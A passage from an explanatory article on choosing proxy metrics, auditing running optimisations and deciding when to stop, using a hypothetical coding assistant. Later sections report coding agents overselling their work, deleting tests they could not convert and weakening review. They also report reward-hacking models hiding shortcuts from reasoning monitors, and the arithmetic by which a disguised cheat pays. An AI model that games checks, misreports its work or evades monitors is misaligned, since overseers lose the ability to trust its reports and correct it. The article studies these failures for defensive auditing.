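| Covariance of sampling errors | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
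| Covariance of measured effects | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A is the better proxy, and both the measured and the corrected values rank it first. But a team has to estimate the measured covariances from a limited number of tests. Subtracting a precisely known correction shrinks the gap between the proxies from 0.8 to 0.2 and leaves the noise in those estimates unchanged. If the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.5, the uncorrected ranking is right about 95% of the time and the corrected one about 66%. Making the corrected ranking right as often would take a standard error one quarter the size, which requires sixteen times as many tests.

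The result depends on the better candidate having the larger shared error. If the two errors were swapped, the measured covariances would be 1.4 for A and 1.8 for B, so the uncorrected ranking would wrongly favour B. A larger archive would make this mistake more likely.

Provenzano checked which case applied using an archive of 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies from one consumer platform. The check split each experiment's customers randomly into halves and measured the proxy on one half and the north star on the other, so that the sampling errors were independent. Ranking the candidates this way gave a similar order to ranking them by shared error, with a rank correlation of 0.65, so the archive resembled the first example, where subtraction reduces accuracy.

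The archive's north star, short-term profit, had a *reliability* of 0.104, meaning only about a tenth of the variation in its measured effects came from true differences between changes. In a simulation built to match the archive, Provenzano compared how often various methods ranked two candidates correctly.

| Treatment of shared error | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Kept, with a correction for noise in the proxy alone | 85% |
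| Kept, no correction | 82% |
| Partly removed | 79% |
| Fully removed, two versions | 73% and 64% |

When Provenzano rebuilt the simulation with no shared error, the uncorrected method fell from 82% to 60%, below most of the corrected methods. So it had done well before because the shared error contained useful information.

The evidence from real tests is weaker. On experiments that Provenzano kept out of the ranking, the methods ranked in nearly the order the simulation predicted, but no single difference was statistically significant. Fifty-five of the candidates are combinations of the same 14 metrics. Among those 14 alone, the rank correlation falls from 0.65 to 0.50, with an interval that includes zero. A few tests with large effects also dominate the archive, so for a typical candidate it provides only about as much information as ten equally informative tests would.

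Subtraction becomes worthwhile when the north star is less noisy or the archive is larger. In the simulation, the better of the two full corrections beat the uncorrected method with 262 tests at a reliability of 0.60, and with 1,000 tests at 0.37. At a reliability of 0.10, it still did worse than the uncorrected method with 1,000 tests.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because Bibaut and colleagues aim to estimate covariances accurately and Provenzano aims to rank proxies correctly. Chou's weights depend on the size of the covariances, so a team that calculates them should remove the shared error. A team that only needs a shortlist from a few hundred noisy tests should first split its customers as Provenzano did, and leave the error in if the two rankings are similar. The split can also replace subtraction, but the estimates are noisier. Chou tried it on the Netflix data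 and got nearly the same slope as without the split, probably because those tests had millions of users.

Shared error can also make a proxy look better than it is when a team checks its choice. In Provenzano's archive, the uncorrected method scored 0.25 on new tests when different customers supplied the data for each decision and for its result, and 0.56 when the same customers supplied both. The safer procedure, from *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), is to add up what each rule for shipping changes would have gained over past tests. Netflix used this procedure to compare a new proxy with its old one on 123 tests, and adopted the new one.

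### Predicting the long-term result from the first two weeks

A team can predict a slow metric instead of replacing it with a different one. A *surrogate index* is a prediction of each user's long-term outcome from early measurements. The difference in average prediction between the experiment's two groups estimates the long-term effect. This estimate is right only if the change affects the long-term outcome entirely through those early measurements, and if the relationship between the measurements and the outcome stays the same.

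Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked a simple version of the surrogate index at Netflix. It predicted a user's daily average of a metric over 63 days from that metric's values on the first 14 days. They compared each prediction with the actual 63-day result for 1,098 new versions of personalisation algorithms.

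| Check against the 63-day result | Result |
|---|---|
| Same conclusion (better, worse or no clear effect) | About 95% |
| Versions the index would ship that were significantly better after 63 days | 79% |
| Significantly better versions that the index would ship | 65% |
| Versions the index would ship that were significantly worse after 63 days | None |

The 95% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. About 79% of the 63-day results showed no clear effect, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, and both figures come from the same users, so chance variation in those days affects both. The lack of harmful launches is more reassuring, though it covers only two months and one kind of change.

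An index that finds 65% of the improvements needs about 1.5 times as many tests (1/0.65) to find the same number. A team can run up to four times as many tests in the same period if each lasts two weeks instead of two months, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the faster cycle is probably better. They assume that the additional tests would evaluate equally good ideas and that the gains add up.

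Participants in the workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues broadly agreed that the early value of the north star metric is often hard to beat as a predictor, and that effects seldom change direction later. The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. For a random group of users, Facebook turned off some quality filters, chiefly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher after a year. An optimiser scored on a few weeks of activity would have wrongly removed the filters and kept sending the less relevant notifications.

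### Changes that an optimiser selects for their proxy score

An archive of past experiments shows how the proxy and the north star moved when people designed the changes, usually to help users. As with the extreme scores described earlier, the relationship between the two metrics may not hold for changes that an optimiser selects *because* they raise the proxy.

Schultzberg, in *When Proxy Metrics Break*, describes how a proxy can mislead at Spotify, where the goal is long-term retention and the number of songs users like could serve as a proxy. Better recommendations increase both likes and retention, but a larger like button can increase likes without improving the recommendations. Schultzberg has seen teams raise a proxy by 20% and later find that the long-term metric it stood for had barely moved.

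Sigerson and colleagues give a similar example. Past tests may show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team could then raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, but it would no longer predict day-60 activity. They add that a proxy works well only for the kind of change it was learned from, so one learned from notification tests can mislead in ranking tests. Teams also stop obviously harmful tests early, so archives contain little evidence about how proxies behave when a change is harmful.

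Blending in the north star offers less protection than one might expect. In Chou's simulated setting, suppose an optimiser finds a change that raises the proxy by 3 and lowers the north star by 0.1. In a test with 20,000 users per version, the fall would be 2.5 standard errors, yet the blend would be

0.114 × 3 − 0.886 × 0.1 = 0.25

This is far above the 0.06 needed to ship. The rule would reject the change only if the north star fell by about 0.32, which is more than three times the size of a typical effect. The formula allows this because a large north star loss almost never occurs alongside a proxy gain of 3 in the archive, where a gain of that size goes with a north star gain of about 0.24, give or take 0.06.

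A team that includes the north star in the blend can also use it as a gate, rejecting any change that clearly lowers it, however much the proxy rises. The gate would stop this change with 20,000 users per version. With 2,000, the same fall is only 0.8 standard errors, which would usually be too small to trigger the gate. The team can also hold back any change whose proxy gain is larger than any in the archive, or whose effects on the proxy and the north star are far from the archive's usual pattern.

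The more lasting remedy is to build an archive from the optimiser's own changes. The team would pick some of the optimiser's candidates at random, including ones with middling proxy scores, and run them long enough to measure the north star. If it tested only the winners, it would not learn whether a higher proxy score makes any difference to the north star. The archive will be small at first, and Sigerson and colleagues note that a team needs at least as many long tests as there are metrics in the proxy. A team with only a handful of tests should therefore begin with the early value of the north star and perhaps one other metric. It will also have to sample and test again as the optimiser finds new kinds of change.

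## Auditing a running optimisation and deciding when to stop

Because an optimiser can break the link between a proxy and the outcome, a team has to keep measuring the outcome during the run, using a signal that isn't part of the score. It should also decide in advance which results would make it stop the run.

### A loop for the coding assistant

For the invented coding assistant, the team can arrange its signals in four stages.

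| Stage | What the team measures | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Whether the assistant's code builds on stored requests, and whether errors and latency stay within fixed limits | Which candidates go on to the tests |
| Filter | Pass rate on 500 fixed tasks | Which candidates may reach live users |
| Score | Share of all live requests that end in an edit still in place a day later | Which version ships |
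| Audit | Whether users got their task done, checked after two weeks in a random sample of sessions | Whether the optimisation continues |

The build and error checks come first because they take only minutes and keep broken candidates from being tested. The tests need a looser rule because even a good version of this assistant solves only about 60% of the tasks. If run-to-run noise is 1.5 points and the team drops candidates that score more than 4 points below the current version, it will drop about 3% of the candidates that are just as good as that version.

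The filter can accidentally become the real objective. The assistant has 10,000 sessions a day, and each version in a live test needs about 37,600 sessions, so a two-week test has room for the current version and two candidates. If the optimiser proposes 200 candidates in that time and the team sends the two with the best test scores to users, 198 are eliminated on test scores and only the last two are compared on user behaviour. Picking both at random from the candidates that pass the filter avoids this but gives up some gains, because better test scores often do mean better work. Sending one top scorer and one random candidate is a reasonable compromise. The random candidates also show how test scores relate to user outcomes for changes that weren't selected for their scores.

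The team scores the assistant by dividing the number of edits users keep by the total number of requests. Kept edits reflect what users wanted, and there are enough of them to compare two versions in about eight days. Because the total includes every request, the assistant gains nothing by avoiding difficult ones. Cursor noticed Composer doing this only because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code.

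Verified outcomes are closer to the goal than proxy metrics, but with 150 reviews a week, the weekly success rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. This is too imprecise to choose between candidates that differ by one point, though several months of reviews can show whether the chosen versions have helped.

### When a different order is better

A team whose product has few users cannot use their behaviour as the score. At 200 sessions a day, comparing two versions would take more than a year. The team would do better to strengthen its tests, use them as the score, and have experts review the final candidates. It can still audit 150 sessions a week, because that is only about a tenth of its traffic.

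Candidates that could cause irreversible harm need more checks before release. If a candidate deletes a user's files in one session in 10,000, a live test with 37,600 sessions will harm about four people, while an audit of 150 sessions has only a 1.5% chance of including a case. The team should restrict what the assistant can delete, run adversarial tests on each candidate in a copy of the environment, and require expert approval before anyone uses it. The team should reject any candidate that fails these checks, however much it increases kept edits.

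Sometimes tests capture the whole objective. If the task is to speed up a sorting function, a program can compare the new function's output with the old one's on as many inputs as needed, and a benchmark can time it on realistic data. The optimiser can then score each version by its running time and reject any version that changes the output. Measuring live user behaviour as well would only add delay and noise.

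### What an audit can find in ordinary sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some sessions came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model judged each transcript against a detailed rubric for two behaviours. *Overselling* means making misleading or false claims about the work, and *monitor evasion* means weakening tests or review without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

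| Severe cases | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The often-quoted figure of about 2% therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both collections, severe overselling occurred in about 1%.

In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of integration tests, but it had deleted one it could not convert. The code compiled and passed linting, so a build gate would have accepted it, and a user who trusted the summary would probably have kept it. An auditor therefore has to check the agent's actions as well as its summary.

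The large difference between the collections means a team cannot assume a published rate applies to its own product. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each handled a different, non-random set of sessions. The judge had only transcripts, so it could not detect faults that appeared after a session ended. The rubric was designed with particular care to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so it may have missed some real ones.

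### How many sessions to review

If a fault occurs in a share p of sessions, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, the team needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p.

| Sessions with the fault | Sessions to review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At half an hour each, 149 reviews take about 75 hours. The formula holds only if reviewers recognise every fault they meet. If they recognise 70%, the team needs 213 reviews for a fault that affects 2% of sessions. Sessions that the team cannot resolve, such as those where the user never replies, are a bigger problem. If they make up 10% of the sample, they could contain every case of a fault that affects 2%. The team should take no more than one session from each user to keep the sessions independent.

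Seeing a fault once gives only a rough idea of how common it is. One case in 149 sessions is compatible with any rate from nearly zero to about 3.7%.

A second, targeted sample can find faults sooner. Suppose a fault affects 2% of sessions, and an automatic check flags 5% of sessions, such as those in which the agent deleted a test. If half of the sessions with the fault are flagged, one flagged session in five has it, and reviewing 14 flagged sessions gives a 95% chance of seeing it. But only the random sample can estimate the overall rate or find faults that nobody thought to flag.

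### The score rises and the audit stays flat

If a small audit sample shows no improvement, users may have gained nothing, or the sample may have been too small to detect a modest gain. The team can better tell which is true if it writes down how much improvement it expects before the audit.

Suppose that, based on past experiments, a team expects the rise in kept edits to have increased task success by 8 points. The team reviews 150 sessions a week, half from the current version and half from randomly chosen users kept on a frozen baseline. After twelve weeks it has 900 of each, and the difference in success has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the measured gain is 1 point, the 95% interval runs from −3.5 to 5.5. Users may have gained a little, but the 8-point gain that justified using the score is very unlikely. If the team had expected a gain of only 2 points, the same result would have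 been consistent with both that gain and no gain.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A team that tests each week's new sample separately at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in twelve weeks. It should set a few decision dates in advance or use a stricter threshold at each check.

A similar gap between activity and results appears in company-level data. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used about 300 million work records from 718 firms, covering January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes at firms that adopted coding agents with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. For example, if output started at 100 in both groups and rose to 125 among adopters and 110 among the others, 15 of the 25 points would be attributed to adoption.

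After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 20%, and pull requests by 23%. The numbers of finished issues (tasks whose code had gone into use) and finished projects rose slightly but not significantly. The estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision, so Chen and Stratton conclude that code review had become a bottleneck.

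An optimiser scored on lines of code would have counted this as a large success. However, the data are consistent with a gain of up to 12%, so the study cannot show that agents failed to help. The firms also chose when to adopt agents, so the comparison is valid only if adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way as the other firms. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long approvals and trials took. That is plausible, but a firm expecting a busy year might have hurried its approvals, and some firms may have tightened their review rules when they adopted agents.

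The number of finished issues is also a proxy, and Chen and Stratton did not measure whether the finished software helped its users. The count would have understated progress if each issue had become larger, so they predicted how long each would take an engineer and found no change in the average. All the firms used the same analytics company, Jellyfish, and the data end before the current generation of agents. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that a November revision extends the data to August 2026 and covers 655 firms, and reads it as further evidence that review is the bottleneck.

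*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found a similar pattern with larger effects. Once developers were using autonomous agents, commits had risen by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%, and the effect was even smaller at stages closer to release. Quartz (2026), reporting on a May version of the research, puts the rise in releases at 20%. The two studies differ on whether finished work clearly rose, but in both it rose much less than the amount of code.

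### Changes in behaviour and complaints

An optimiser can make a behaviour more common without anyone rewarding it directly. Suppose the assistant ends 20% of its edits with a confident claim that everything works, and users keep 75% of those edits but only 60% of the others. If each round of training reproduces only the kept edits, the odds of such a claim rise by a quarter each round. After ten rounds, about 70% of edits end with one, whether or not the code has improved. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a formal framework for measuring such pressures during reinforcement learning.

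The team should therefore track several behaviours that the score doesn't measure, such as how often the assistant asks questions, declines a request, deletes a test or claims to have finished. It needs a comparison group to interpret them. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same changes appeared among 228 developers in projects without agents, so the cause was probably something wider than the agents. For the coding assistant, users on the frozen baseline can serve as the comparison group.

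Complaints can reveal a problem even as their total number falls. Suppose 200 users complain in one month, 10 of them because the assistant falsely said it had finished. Three months later, 120 complain, 60 of them for that reason. A dashboard of total complaints would show a 40% fall, even though complaints about false reports had increased sixfold. Reading the complaints and sorting them by cause would reveal the increase and takes an afternoon.

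### Keeping the audit out of the objective

If an audit shows a problem, adding its result to the score can remove the behaviour that the audit detects while leaving the behaviour that it misses.

A penalty for detected cheating shows why. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.3, successful cheating earns 1, and detected cheating earns −2. If the monitor detects a share q of cheating, cheating earns 1 − 3q on average, which is more than an honest attempt earns whenever q is below about 23%. A crude cheat that the monitor catches half the time earns −0.5 and disappears, while a disguised version that it catches 10% of the time earns 0.7 and becomes more common. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes this argument more generally and adds that further training can improve an agent's ability to evade the monitor.

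Google saw a related effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

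If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. A team that audited the model by searching its reasoning for such terms would have seen a large improvement while the problem grew. In a comparable run where the reward process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This is only one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model.

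One argument for training on a good monitor is that ignoring what it detects wastes information. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the reward could produce more capable and better-behaved agents when optimisation was light. Under heavier optimisation, the models learned to hide their intentions. The essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* emphasises this result in arguing that developers should never train on such a signal. A team that cannot tell when light optimisation becomes heavy is safer keeping the reasoning out of the reward. Even then, the reasoning may not reveal cheating, as the runs by Golechha and colleagues showed.

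A monitor of an agent's actions, such as the Qwen Team's, is easier to justify as part of the reward, but a team that uses one this way then needs a separate audit to find the cheating the monitor misses.

The team's decisions can also make the audit part of the objective. Suppose every run is harmful and an audit passes 20% of harmful runs by chance. If the team restarts with a new random seed after each failure, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the first five runs will pass. The team should find and fix the cause before restarting, draw a new sample for each audit, and record how many attempts it has made. It can turn a fault found in the audit into a new test, as long as the next audit also looks for other faults.

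### Early stopping

A common rule is to stop when the score stops improving, as the Quran experiment did. This saves computing time but doesn't protect users, because the score also stops improving once the optimiser has found a loophole that gives the highest possible score.

Stopping while the proxy score is still rising can leave users better off. The best experimental evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that the gold score peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. A team with only a small audit sample will notice such a peak late, so it should save earlier versions in case it needs to return to one.

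In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2023, Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the goal during the run. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies place every policy at a point in a space where a reward function corresponds to a direction, and moving in that direction raises the reward fastest. Suppose the goal's direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. If training moves the policy at an angle φ from the proxy's direction, the goal is certain to improve as long as

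θ + φ < 90°

At first, training can move almost straight along the proxy. Later it reaches limits on what any policy can do and has to move along them, so φ grows. If θ is 30°, the rule is to stop when φ reaches 60°, even though the proxy is still rising.

The guarantee requires an upper limit for θ, which a software team rarely knows. The rule is also cautious, because it stops as soon as any goal within that angle could get worse, even though the actual goal might have kept improving. Karwowski and colleagues tested it in small simulated environments, where they could calculate the frequencies exactly. For a coding agent, the result supports the principle of stopping before the proxy peaks but does not give a usable number.

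### Caps and refreshed tests

A cap on the number of candidates needs less information. In the earlier model with loopholes, the best search size was about 130 candidates when one in 1,000 was a loophole and a little over 20 when one in 100 was. By the 3/n rule given earlier, finding no loophole in 300 random candidates rules out only rates above about 1%, so under the same assumptions a cautious cap would be around 20. Finding none in 3,000 would support a cap of about 130. These caps come from a calculation with invented distributions, so a team should treat them as starting points and raise them if audits of the top scorers stay clean. The cap must apply to all candidates since the tests were last refreshed, including those from abandoned runs.

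Refreshing the tests can make it safe to continue optimising. The team writes new tests from the original task descriptions and compares the pass rates. If the current version passes 90% of the old tests but only 75% of 100 equally difficult new ones, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, and further work on the old tests is unlikely to help users much. The team can then add the new tests to the filter and keep the old ones to catch new faults. The new tests need to be as difficult as the old ones because harder tests also lower the pass rate, which partly explains SpecBench's held-out gap.

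Two earlier results favour refreshing. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gain from new labels, though their runs did not test this, and Zeng and colleagues' repeated repairs succeeded. Neither result shows how often a team should refresh, but doing it whenever the optimisation reaches its cap, or whenever an audit finds a new exploit, at least ties the work to the amount of optimisation.

If an audit finds a fault, halting the optimiser leaves users with the faulty version. The team has to restore an earlier one, and the last version before the audit may already have the fault. If the team has saved 64 versions and the fault persisted once it appeared, checking the middle version and repeatedly halving the remaining range finds the first faulty one in six checks. This works only if the team can test for the fault reliably.
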